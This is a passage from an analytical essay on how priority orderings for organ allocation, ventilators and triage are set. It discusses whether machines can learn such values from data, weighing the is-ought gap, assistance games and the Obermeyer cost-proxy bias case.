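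The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, the national body that writes allocation policy, sets the weights. Simulation informed the original choice. Valapour and co-authors built several versions of the score with different weights on urgency, survival and distance, estimated how each would affect deaths on the waiting list and after transplant, and presented the findings to the network's lung committee. Such a simulation can estimate the effects of different weights, but the committee still has to decide which trade-offs to accept.

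According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, the lung committee unanimously opposed the recent change because it feared that more of the most urgent patients would die waiting. The board adopted it anyway in November 2025 through an emergency procedure that skipped the usual prior public comment. The public could comment only around May 2026, when the change took effect.

HRSA's reason was that hospitals and organ agencies were increasingly bypassing the ranked list, a trend that correlated with the introduction of the score in 2023. Shorter distances should make the list easier to follow. The concern is legitimate because a ranking can't protect patients if it is ignored, but HRSA says the change will not end the practice. An anonymous transplant physician commenting on the proposal claimed that bypassing had already declined under public scrutiny.

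Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, wrote that the transplant rate for people with blood type O fell unexpectedly after the score was introduced, because the simulations had underestimated the effect of dropping an older rule that favoured identical blood types. A correction six months later raised the points for blood type to 5.0, and the recent change lowered them to 4.7. RT Magazine reports that researchers who modelled the new weights found that they affected about 24% of the highest-priority candidates, and that candidates with blood type O were among those who lost more priority.

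None of this shows that the score is worse overall than what it replaced. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list since the score's introduction, but that evidence predates the new weights.

### Livers in the United Kingdom

The UK scheme for livers combines a lexical ordering with a score. Under NHSBT's policy, most livers from adult donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria go first to "super-urgent" patients, then to patients with hepatoblastoma (a childhood liver cancer), then to people who need a liver together with an intestine, a heart or a lung. The score ranks the remaining patients, most of them adults who can wait for a while, and cannot move anyone into a higher tier.

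It measures transplant benefit, which is how much longer a patient can expect to live with this particular liver than without a transplant. This is the "greatest gain" rule from the example, with gain measured in time instead of chances. A working group recommended it in 2014, after NHSBT asked for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the previous system, in which livers went to hospitals by region and then to patients by estimated need. In the first two years after the change in 2018, deaths on the waiting list fell, and survival after transplant did not get worse.

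The score also turned out to favour older patients. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) attributes much of the problem to a five-year limit on the follow-up used to calculate benefit. (PSC is a chronic disease of the bile ducts that often begins before the age of 40, and NLOS is the National Liver Offering Scheme.) Two invented patients show how a limit can do this:

| Patient | Years lived out of the next five, without and with transplant | Benefit within five years | Total years lived, without and with transplant | Lifetime benefit |
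|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 28 | 4.0 and 4.7 | 0.7 | 8 and 30 | 22 |
| Aged 64 | 2.0 and 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 and 12 | 9.5 |

The younger patient would probably survive most of the five years anyway, so a transplant can add little in that time. Nearly all the benefit comes later, and the score does not include it. According to research quoted by PSC Support, the predicted benefit was greater for older patients, some of them not ill enough to meet the usual threshold for a transplant, than for many younger patients with severe disease.

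The choice of a time limit, seemingly a statistical detail, determined whose years counted and put older patients first without a committee having to vote for that priority. Counting years over a whole lifetime would reverse the priority, but it would depend on forecasts reaching decades ahead. Someone who thinks the patient with the least time left has the strongest claim might prefer the shorter limit.

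Managers have since adjusted the score. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* records that the scheme began with statistical models from 2014, and that its monitors soon raised concern about the number of livers offered to patients with the most common liver cancer. PSC Support says an adjustment for these patients followed, and asked whether it had worked. NHSBT updated the model's estimates in October 2022 and set the factor for being a hospital inpatient to zero in May 2023. The five-year limit was still in place in September 2025.

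A formal review that year recommended larger changes. The charity PSC Support responded to a draft of the review in its statement *NLOS*. It backed proposals to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, to base the score on need, including quality of life, and to give patients an appeal and a tool for calculating their own scores. It also complained that adjustments agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years. PSC Support speaks for a group that stands to gain from the changes, but it reports that the review itself linked the disadvantage to the weight on age. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that work on implementing it would follow.

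### When scarcity changes the order

All these forms rely on the ordering staying the same when the supply changes. Under many crisis plans, however, the ordering switches from "sickest first" to "most likely to survive" when supplies run short. After Hurricane Katrina cut off a New Orleans hospital in 2005, staff first evacuated the patients who could walk and left the critically ill until last.

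The obvious way to program a priority ordering is as a switch between rules, but the switch can contradict itself if it depends on how well patients are doing. Echenique and colleagues show this with an example of two patients and one ventilator. The frail patient has a 0.1 chance of survival and the stronger one 0.5, and the ventilator would double either patient's chance. The program must maximize average survival in a crisis, defined as welfare below 0.4, and help the worst-off patient otherwise.

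- If the program assumes a crisis, the stronger patient gets the ventilator. The chances become 0.1 and 1.0, which average 0.55, so there was no crisis.
- If it assumes normal times, the frail patient gets the ventilator. The worst-off patient's chance is then 0.2, so there was a crisis after all.

Their solution, which they first circulated in January 2026, lets the priority change gradually and requires the answer to agree with itself. Welfare v is a blend of the average chance of survival, m, and the worst-off patient's chance, n:

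v = (1 − ρ(v)) × m + ρ(v) × n

The function ρ(v) is the weight on the worst-off, and it rises from 0 to 1 as welfare rises. Since v appears on both sides of the equation, the program has to find the value that makes them equal. In the simplest case, where ρ(v) = v, the solution is v = m / (1 + m − n).

Now imagine 1,000 patients, 180 of them frail, with the same chances as before:

| Ventilators | Who gets them first | Expected survivors | Worst-off patient's chance | Welfare v |
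|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Frail | 656 | 0.2 | 0.451 |
| 600 | Stronger | 728 | 0.1 | 0.447 |
| 300 | Frail | 506 | 0.2 | 0.387 |
| 300 | Stronger | 578 | 0.1 | 0.391 |

Under the model, the best policy is to treat the frail first with 600 ventilators and the stronger first with 300. In both cases, treating the frail first reduces the expected number of survivors by 72 and raises the worst-off patient's chance from 0.1 to 0.2. A score that added a fixed multiple of n to m would therefore select the same policy both times, as would any fixed ranking of frail against stronger patients.

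With fewer than 180 ventilators, the model puts the stronger patients first, whatever the survival figures or the shape of ρ. There are too few ventilators for all the frail patients, so at least one still has a 0.1 chance of survival under either policy. Putting the frail first therefore saves fewer lives without improving the worst-off patient's chance. This conclusion depends on judging the frail by their single worst case, so someone who cared about how many frail patients got help would not accept it.

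A programmer can still code this rule, because the formula never changes. But the program needs data on the state of the whole hospital before it can rank two patients, and someone has to choose ρ. A hospital could avoid the circular calculation by declaring a crisis whenever, say, fewer than a tenth of its ventilators were free. Echenique and colleagues rightly object that someone would then have to justify that cut-off and the rule attached to it, though someone would also have to justify the curve.

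The triage version's central assumption is that if an unequal outcome is better than an equal one, it remains better when everyone's prospects shrink in proportion. Echenique and colleagues also work out the consequences of the reverse assumption, under which hardship increases the priority of the worst-off. They suggest that it could fit vaccination, where a planner might protect the most vulnerable early in a pandemic, when few people are immune, and turn to efficiency later. The same health ministry might therefore want scarcity to increase the priority of stronger patients for ventilators but of frailer people for vaccines.

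## Why is it argued that people must set these values?

The lung and liver schemes depend on numbers that did not come from medical forecasts, such as the 18.9 points for being under 18. DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, argue that people should keep control of such numbers. The three US Air Force officers divide a decision into four steps: listing the options, listing each option's possible results, estimating how likely each result is, and putting a value on each result. They would leave the first three steps to machines, with occasional human help, and reserve the fourth for commanders.

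In one example, a commander assigns 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. Destroying one carrier without losses then scores the same as destroying two carriers and losing two jets. If she strongly prefers one of these outcomes, the points are wrong and she should change them.

The argument for reserving that last step has four premises:

1. Data record what people did, said or suffered.
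2. No statement about what anyone ought to do follows from such records without a normative premise, meaning one that itself says what is right, good or required.
3. When two patients' claims conflict, no later outcome shows which choice was right, so developers have nothing to score a model against.
4. Whoever chooses the data, the label and the error measure has already chosen a value.

These premises could support a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak conclusion is that someone must decide what the model should learn and what counts as a mistake. The strong conclusion is that a machine cannot learn the order of priority itself from data.

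Someone can accept the weak conclusion and reject the strong one. A hospital director who tells developers to reproduce the surgical team's choices has chosen a target, but she may not know whether the team puts prisoners before soldiers. The model would learn that from the records. The same could apply to the commander with the carriers. DeWees and colleagues suggest that developers show commanders hypothetical choices to help them refine their values. Software could adjust the points to fit her answers, so the exchange rate between jets and carriers would come from data about her.

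### What follows from a record

The second premise goes back to David Hume, who complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality moved from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) uses a modern version by the philosopher Daniel Singer, which states that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a "relevantly normative" conclusion. In a valid argument, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. The word "relevantly" excludes trivial cases, such as inferring from "the soldier is wounded" that either he is wounded or he ought to go first.

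A developer who ignored the gap might reason like this:

- In 200 incidents, the team treated its own soldier before an enemy prisoner.
- So the soldier ought to go first.

Adding the premise "what this team does is right" would make the argument valid. But anyone who doubts the conclusion will also doubt that premise, and the 200 incidents are not evidence for it.

Kim and colleagues trace some of the confusion to the word "values", which can mean what people want or what ethical principles require. Researchers can discover what people want by watching them, but not what ethical principles require. One French doctor admitted that putting a compatriot first breaks ethical rules. A model trained on that doctor's choices would learn to put compatriots first, but not that doing so breaks the rules.

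Kim and colleagues reject the general premise that machines ought to have our values, although they agree that supplying it would formally avoid the fallacy. Their objection is that most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery. Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, after some of them fed it racist abuse and it replied in kind. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) adds that the premise is self-defeating, because people do not want to have the values they observe in others.

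These examples count against imitating everyone, but less strongly against a narrower premise, such as "experienced surgeons who are rested and under no pressure usually get the order right". Teaching hospitals assume something like this whenever a senior doctor trains a junior one. The narrower premise is still normative, so Hume's point still applies, but a developer who accepts it can take the rest of the ordering from records.

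The gap applies to people as much as to machines. A committee that has only casualty figures cannot validly derive a priority from them either. So the first two premises establish that someone needs a normative premise, but not where people get theirs or whether a machine could get one in the same way.

Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that behaviour is an especially poor guide to people's values. A person who picks one option over another may be acting on a deep commitment or a whim, conforming, misunderstanding the question, or trying to influence the machine. The recorded choice is the same in each case, and Spizzirri holds that no amount of further behavioural data resolves the ambiguity. That seems too strong, because a whim tends to disappear when researchers repeat the question, a misunderstanding when they explain it again, and conformity when they ask in private.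 More data can therefore help establish what someone is committed to, though not whether the commitment is right.

### Learning from examples

People seem to pick up many of their values from examples. A junior surgeon who spends a year in a field hospital learns who goes first, probably without anyone stating a rule. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced a model called Delphi, defends teaching machines in a similar way, with examples from ordinary people rather than rules from moral authorities. It appeals to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 outlined a procedure for ethics that starts from competent people's judgments about particular cases.

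Rawls's idea grew into the method of reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their judgments about cases with general principles and revise either until the two fit. Suppose a surgeon believes that only medical need should affect priority, but also that a medic hurt while rescuing others should be treated before a bystander with the same wound. She can't keep both beliefs unchanged, so she drops one or looks for a principle that accommodates the medic. Her judgments serve as evidence in this method. W. D. Ross, whom Kim and colleagues quote, compared the moral convictions of thoughtful people to the sense-perceptions that natural science relies on.

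If judgments can be evidence, the second premise proves less than it seems to. The premise is that no *valid* argument leads from records to an "ought", but none leads from past patients to the next one either. If eighty of the last hundred casualties survived, casualty 101 may still die, yet the data can support a forecast. A large collection of careful judgments might likewise support an ordering without proving it. But developers will find out if their forecasts are bad, because they will see whether casualty 101 lives. Much of the argument therefore depends on the third premise, that nothing comparable happens with priorities.

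A program could help with the revising by finding the conflict between the surgeon's two beliefs, prompting her to choose which she would rather give up, and learning from her reply. But her colleague might go through the same process and settle on "sickest first" while she settles on "greatest gain". Both positions could be consistent and stable, and the method has no further step for choosing between them.

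Using more people's examples can correct some biases but leave others in place. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (2023) suggests that a model could correct for individuals' narrow experience if it were trained on a much wider range of social circumstances than any one person meets. It also warns that a model that learns case by case may just adopt the biases of those cases. Pooling French and Chadian surgeons' choices might cancel out their loyalties to their own armies, but would not remove a prejudice that both groups share. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* itself requires the set of examples to be "carefully curated", and a curator has to recognise prejudiced examples in order to remove them.

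Moral naturalism challenges the is-ought gap more directly, by holding that moral facts are a kind of natural fact. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, though nobody could have deduced this from the meaning of the word "water". Wrongness may likewise be identical to some natural property, such as causing avoidable suffering. Records of suffering would then be records of wrongs, even if nobody had labelled them that way.

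Even if rightness is a natural property, someone has to establish which one. One naturalist may identify the right order of surgery with the one that saves the most lives, and another with the one that does most for the worst-off patient. They can read the same hospital records and disagree about what those records measure. *Against Coercion* (2026) grants, for the sake of argument, that moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, but leaves open what they are and how people or an AI would discover them. If naturalism is true, data could bear on which order is right, but developers would still need a reason to train on one property rather than another.

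### Scoring a choice without an answer key

The third premise holds only while the aim of triage is in dispute. If a hospital has decided to save as many people as possible, outcomes over several hundred incidents will show whether surgeons should treat the prisoner before the soldier, but not whether that aim was right.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called ASIMOV to test how well autonomous weapons keep to ethical standards. It allotted the programme $5 million in its 2024 budget request, with $22 million to follow in 2025. Peter Asaro, vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, was sceptical. He told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative" and that people develop moral character by sometimes making bad decisions and learning from them.

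If that is how people learn, they must have some way of recognising a bad decision, and one way is regret. The French specialist who withheld blood from a wounded enemy was still wondering about that decision after the man lost a leg. Developers could ask surgeons a year later which choices they would repeat, and train a model on those alone. This would remove some choices that came from panic or from prejudices the surgeons disown. But regret also depends on luck. A surgeon who made the same choice and whose patient kept the leg would have less to regret. A surgeon who let a comrade die while treating an enemy might regret that choice even though it was impartial.

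Agreement among experts is a more common substitute for an outcome. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, describe a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. If the patient refuses, the robot can accept the refusal or contact the doctor. The researchers describe each case by how much better or worse contacting the doctor would do on three duties: preventing harm, providing benefit and respecting the patient's autonomy. A program then searches for a rule that gives the agreed answer in every training case. In their illustration, it finds that the robot should contact the doctor in either of two situations:

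- Contacting the doctor does at least 1 point better on preventing harm.
- Contacting the doctor does at least 2 points better on benefit and no more than 1 point worse on autonomy.

The program learned those thresholds from answers to cases, without anyone writing them, which is a small counterexample to the strong conclusion. But the method learns only from cases where people already agree about the relevant duties, the scores and the better action, while the finished rule also applies to other cases. For example, suppose contacting the doctor would increase benefit by 1 point and reduce autonomy by 1 point, with no harm either way. A robot following the rule would accept the refusal, though the experts may never have agreed about that case.

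People tend to agree less when priorities conflict. Awad and colleagues cite a committee that the German government formed in 2016 to write guidelines for automated vehicles. The committee firmly prohibited distinctions by age or gender, but it was less clear about reducing the number of victims. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, then immediately stated that programming for fewer injuries "may be justifiable". Similarly, emergency physicians have agreed on definitions of the triage categories, but no comparable agreement supports Evans and Sekkarie's ranking of dialysis patients by usefulness.

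Experts can also agree and be wrong. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, two of Awad's co-authors, had earlier trained a system on the intuitions of professional ethicists. Kim and colleagues object that nobody can tell whether ethicists' intuitions track valid principles without an independent way of identifying those principles. In the later paper *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), Kim, Hooker and Donaldson also cite studies in which irrelevant factors swayed professional ethicists as much as they swayed lay people. This weakens the case for treating ethicists' judgments as the correct answers for a machine to learn, and it also raises a concern about having a committee of ethicists write the ordering by hand.

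### Choosing the target, or choosing how to find it

The error measure shows the fourth premise most clearly. Suppose a model estimates each patient's probability p of having an emergency, and a clinic must decide whom to refer to hospital. If a missed emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the expected harm is p × r for not referring a patient and 1 − p for referring them. Referral is then better whenever p is above 1 / (1 + r). If r is 1, the clinic refers patients whose probability is above 50%. If r is 19, it refers those above 5%. A developer who counts every error equally has set r to 1, perhaps without noticing.

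The choice of label can matter even more. Someone could train a model on the same army medical records to predict who survives, whom the surgeon treated first, or who returned to duty within a month. A hospital that gave priority to the patients most likely to return to duty within a month would be practising return-to-duty triage.

The choice of data can also embed a value. In their 2019 paper, Kim and colleagues discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They point out that it might have learned to jostle people if it had been trained on a crowded New York street. They also criticise how other researchers used the Moral Machine, a website that had collected over 30 million responses about whom a driverless car should spare. Those researchers used the responses to estimate how much people in different regions value different kinds of victim, but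 the scenarios did not mention race. Kim and colleagues call that omission an ethical choice. They argue that the results describe the culture poorly because the omission hides racial bias, and that the results are still not ethically sound because nobody has examined the remaining preferences.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed making the choice at a higher level. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. The machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Spizzirri discusses the mathematical form of this idea, called an assistance game, in which the machine treats a person's values as unknowns to estimate.

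For triage, the unknown could be w, the bonus for belonging to one's own force. The system estimates w from a commander's choices, so nobody enters a value. If she puts a soldier ahead of a civilian whose gain from immediate care is 0.20 higher, w must be above 0.20. If she puts a civilian first when the difference is 0.50, w must be below 0.50. The system might next present a case with a difference of 0.35. A few more choices would give the number quite precisely, if she is consistent.

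This reply answers the strong conclusion well but the weak one poorly. Someone still decided that the machine should satisfy preferences rather than meet needs or protect rights, and that it should watch the commander. The wounded soldier and the prisoner have preferences too, and each presumably wants to be treated first, so a machine that served everybody would need a way to combine their preferences. Moving the choice to a higher level can still be worthwhile, because people who can't agree on w may agree on whom to ask, and the system can correct its estimate when it is wrong.

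Spizzirri objects that assistance games only move the is-ought gap, because assuming that human values form a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, is already a normative commitment. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. If Berlin is right, w = 0.38 would represent an exchange rate between loyalty and survival that does not exist. Spizzirri thinks that a system that avoids a single scale still has to act, so it must weigh the values implicitly, pick arbitrarily or ask a person. That is true, but a surgeon with three casualties also has to act, and the person the machine asks will have no common measure either.

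Spizzirri mainly objects to *closed* specifications, which stop changing in response to the activity they govern. This conflicts with part of what DeWees and colleagues recommend, which is to let commanders enter their trade-offs in advance so that systems can act at machine speed. By Spizzirri's standard, a value set by a general can be as much of a problem as one estimated by a program if it isn't updated as the war changes.

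### Principles first, then data

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson want to use data without deriving ethical principles from it. Their hybrid approach starts with an action plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". They then use an ethical principle to derive a test proposition, which must be true for the plan to be ethical. Machine learning and other forms of observation help establish whether the proposition is true.

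They apply this to an ambulance whose driver, or whose software designer, plans to use the siren and lights whenever they would get it there sooner. Their generalization principle requires the agent to be able to believe, rationally, that everyone could follow the same plan while the agent's own reasons still applied. With C(a) standing for agent a's reasons and A(a) for the action, the test is:

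◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

In words, a can rationally believe (◇ₐ) that it is physically possible (P) for every agent x to act this way for these reasons, while a still has the reasons and acts on them. For the ambulance, the question is whether sirens would still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip. If research shows that most drivers would start to ignore the sirens, the plan fails this test. Applying the test requires data about drivers' habits, but the generalization principle itself is not data.

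The scheme has two other principles. One forbids plans that the agent must regard as incompatible with other people's ethical plans, unless those people give informed consent. The other selects the remaining plan with the highest expected utility. Kim and colleagues do not claim that the three principles are exhaustive.

The first two principles settle very little in the case of the soldier, the civilian and the prisoner. The result of the generalization test depends on how the surgeon describes her reasons. "Treat my own soldiers first because they are mine" passes, even though the Geneva Convention forbids it, because she could still do it if every army's surgeons did the same. If her reasons include the hope that enemy doctors will treat captured comrades impartially, the plan fails, because nobody would be impartial if everyone adopted it.

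The autonomy principle also permits any order of treatment, at least if it is applied the way Kim and colleagues apply it to driving. They allow a driver to brake hard for a pedestrian when another car is close behind, because the second car might stop in time, however unlikely that is. By the same reasoning, a surgeon may leave the prisoner until later, because the prisoner has a 5% chance of surviving the wait.

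That leaves utility, which puts the prisoner first if it means survival. In a footnote, Kim and colleagues say that they assume a simple sum because it is close enough for many purposes, but that one could instead do the best for whoever is worst off. The two rules disagree about whether the frail or the stronger patient should get the ventilator, so a simple sum isn't close enough in that case.

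The hybrid makes clear where the value judgment enters, and an auditor could check the facts separately. It does not show which principle is correct, and Kim and colleagues say they are not trying to defend theirs fully. They reject learning the principles from human judgments as viciously circular, because developers would need principles to decide which judgments to trust. Someone who accepts reflective equilibrium would reply that philosophers also test principles against judgments about cases. If "maximize utility" required a surgeon to kill one healthy visitor for organs that would save five patients, many people would take that as evidence against the principle.

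### Judgment that nobody can write down

Some philosophers think moral judgment does not reduce to principles. John McDowell wrote in 1979 that "the best generalizations about how one should behave hold only for the most part". He argued that mechanically applying any moral code, however subtle, will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that general principles play any part in moral judgment.

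Triage rules can fail in cases their wording doesn't anticipate. Under "greatest gain first", a nurse with a dislocated shoulder has to wait, even though five minutes' treatment might let her help save ten others. A programmer can add an exception for casualties who could help, but the next nurse may be too shocked to work, so the exception needs its own exception. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that more precise wording never removes this difficulty, because people still have to judge how a rule applies to a new case. The same problem affects "do no harm" and "only urgent medical reasons".

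*Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) describes an argument against autonomous weapons by the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser. They argue that machines cannot exercise moral judgment because people cannot reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles. The commentary replies that machine learning does not need such a list, since a programmer can have the machine infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases.

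If McDowell is right, his view counts at least as heavily against handwritten rules. A committee that fixes the order of treatment in advance is doing what he thought would go wrong. *Rules*, a paper on how people store moral knowledge, doubts that anyone could find the relevant rules among the many they would need and apply them in time to act. It looks to neural networks for a better model of what people do. On that account, learning from cases is closer to human judgment than following a flowchart is.

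The dispute depends partly on what counts as a rule. A trained network is also a finite set of instructions, though it may contain billions of numbers. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* describes a surveyable standard as one of limited length and complexity. If McDowell means that no surveyable standard captures moral judgment, a large network still could. His claim goes well beyond the fact that written codes have exceptions if he means that no computation of any length could capture it. After examining some simple networks that classify moral cases, the paper also questions whether networks support Dancy's position. People judge cases to be more or less alike, and standards may be needed to say in what respects.

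A machine without moral judgment might also make fewer mistakes than a person who has it. The 2015 commentary describes a hypothetical soldier who understands when an attack is permissible but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a weapon that has no such understanding but picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser partly accept this point, but they answer that people who fight must act for the right moral reasons, which a machine cannot do even when it selects the right target. It is less clear whether that requirement extends to triage, where a casualty would probably prefer the lower error rate, provided everyone agreed on what counted as an error.

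In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes human judgment. He thought people ought not to give some tasks to computers even if computers could perform them. His objection would therefore stand even if a model had learned an excellent ranking of patients from data. It also applies to software that follows values set by people. A commander who enters her trade-offs in advance has chosen between kinds of patient, but nobody chooses between the individual patients when the software later sorts them.

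## Can the ordering be recovered from records of past decisions?

Hospitals hold millions of records of the kind of choice that Weizenbaum wanted to keep for people. Developers can train a model on these records to predict an outcome, such as death within a month, and then rank new patients by the prediction. Or they can train it to imitate clinicians, using labels that record whom the clinicians treated first.

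Predicting outcomes involves value judgements, because somebody has to choose the outcome and decide how to use the forecast. Sorting patients by predicted risk of death follows "sickest first" if the highest risk comes first, but favours the best prognosis if the lowest does. Imitating clinicians' past decisions requires no stated aim, which may appeal to a hospital whose staff disagree about aims. But this approach treats those decisions as worth repeating, including the effects of the clinicians' tiredness, their prejudices and the orders they worked under.

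Past triage decisions also affect the recorded outcomes. If a team leaves "expectant" casualties untreated, nearly all of them die, and a model trained on their charts will predict death for similar patients. The French team that judged a comrade hopeless could easily have added such a chart if it had not changed its mind and operated.

### Cost as a proxy for need

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers train a model to predict in place of the thing that matters. The best-known medical case comes from US "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are limited, so health systems use a risk score to decide who gets priority. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used score. Unusually for outsiders, they had its inputs, outputs and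 target. They also had the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. PBS identified the product as Optum's Impact Pro in *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*.

The software predicted each patient's total medical spending from the previous year's insurance claims. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

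Cost seemed a reasonable choice because sicker people generally cost more, insurers record spending carefully, and the programmes were partly meant to save money. The health systems also assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from extra care, but a forecast of spending cannot test that assumption.

The cost forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

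This happened because the health system spent $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other causes, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of medicine, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Whatever caused the spending gap, an accurate forecast of spending reproduced it.

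To measure the effect on priority, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They also trained new models on different labels, still without race:

| How the top 3% were selected | Share who were Black |
|---|---|
| Original score | 17.7% |
| New model predicting total cost | 14.1% |
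| New model predicting flare-ups of chronic conditions | 26.7% |
| Simulation with equal illness at the cut-off | 46.5% |

The simulation used patients' actual health, which a forecast can only approximate. That probably explains much of the difference between the last two rows. Changing the label still nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, even though each model predicted the other's target reasonably well.

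A model trained on the doctors' decisions would have relearned most of the software's bias, because the doctors made those decisions after the software had flagged patients to them. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

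The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they tried a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health. This reduced the bias by 86% according to Chicago Booth, and by 84% according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In the same news report, Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", because cost was only one of several factors meant to guide selection, and the doctor's expertise was the most important. But the enrolment figures show that doctors corrected very little of the bias. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group, reported that New York's Department of Financial Services was also investigating Impact Pro.

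*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 article, cautions that the findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's national check weakens that objection for this product. For other products, Obermeyer and colleagues note that an actuarial society's review judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

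Researchers now treat checking the choice of label as standard practice. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, from 2022, includes a check on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Chin and colleagues proposed general principles for health care algorithms in *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method for finding which of several labels is least distorted. On the data from the Obermeyer case, AEquity needed 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of risk factors used as inputs matters when the label is a proxy.

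These methods can compare labels only after someone has defined need. The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for need. By that count, a patient with mild hypertension, arthritis and obesity has three times the need of a patient with cancer alone. A developer who used avoidable hospital costs as the label would rank them differently, and the patients' records could not show which label was right.

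### What a refusal to refer reveals

Imitation raises a different problem, which is easiest to see in a yes-or-no decision. The clinic described earlier should send a patient to hospital whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1 / (1 + k), where k is how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. With k = 10, the threshold is one in eleven, as Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They also point out that decisions can reveal only the ratio k. A doctor who comes to think both mistakes are twice as bad as before will make the same referrals.

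An observer who knows the true risks can use the formula to estimate k from past decisions. If a doctor refers a patient with a risk of 0.18 but not one with a risk of 0.15, her threshold lies between those numbers, and her k lies between about 4.6 and 5.7.

That calculation assumes she judged the risks correctly. Here are two doctors who both decline to refer a patient whose true risk is 0.15:

| | First doctor | Second doctor |
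|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio, k | 5 | 10 |
| Threshold for referral | 0.167 | 0.091 |
| Her estimate of the risk | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Decision | No referral | No referral |

The second doctor minds missed emergencies twice as much as the first, but she has underestimated the risk. More records of her decisions won't necessarily reveal this difference in priorities. If she judges every risk at 6/11 of its true value, she starts referring patients at a true risk of 0.167, exactly where the first doctor does, and their decisions would match even across ten thousand charts.

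The difference matters when someone acts on the estimate. Better training in diagnosis would lead the second doctor to refer this patient, but would not change the first doctor's decision. A developer who inferred k = 5 from the second doctor's charts and combined it with accurate forecasts would build a system that keeps this patient at home, even though by the second doctor's own values the patient should go to hospital.

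One remedy is to have doctors write down a probability before they decide. *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (2021) found that measuring people's beliefs helps to separate different kinds of mistake, though estimating the whole process takes further variation in the data. More generally, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) explains that to infer beliefs, researchers must either go well beyond ordinary choice data or assume that the value of a reward doesn't depend on which event occurs. If they paid a doctor $100 when her forecast came true, for example, they would have to assume that the money was worth as much to her on a day when her patient died as on a day when he recovered. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes the same trade-off and notes that people often overlook it in practice.

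Asking doctors for their probability estimates can also be unreliable, because a doctor who expects a lawyer to read the chart may write a probability that fits the decision she has already made.

### Can any values explain any behaviour?

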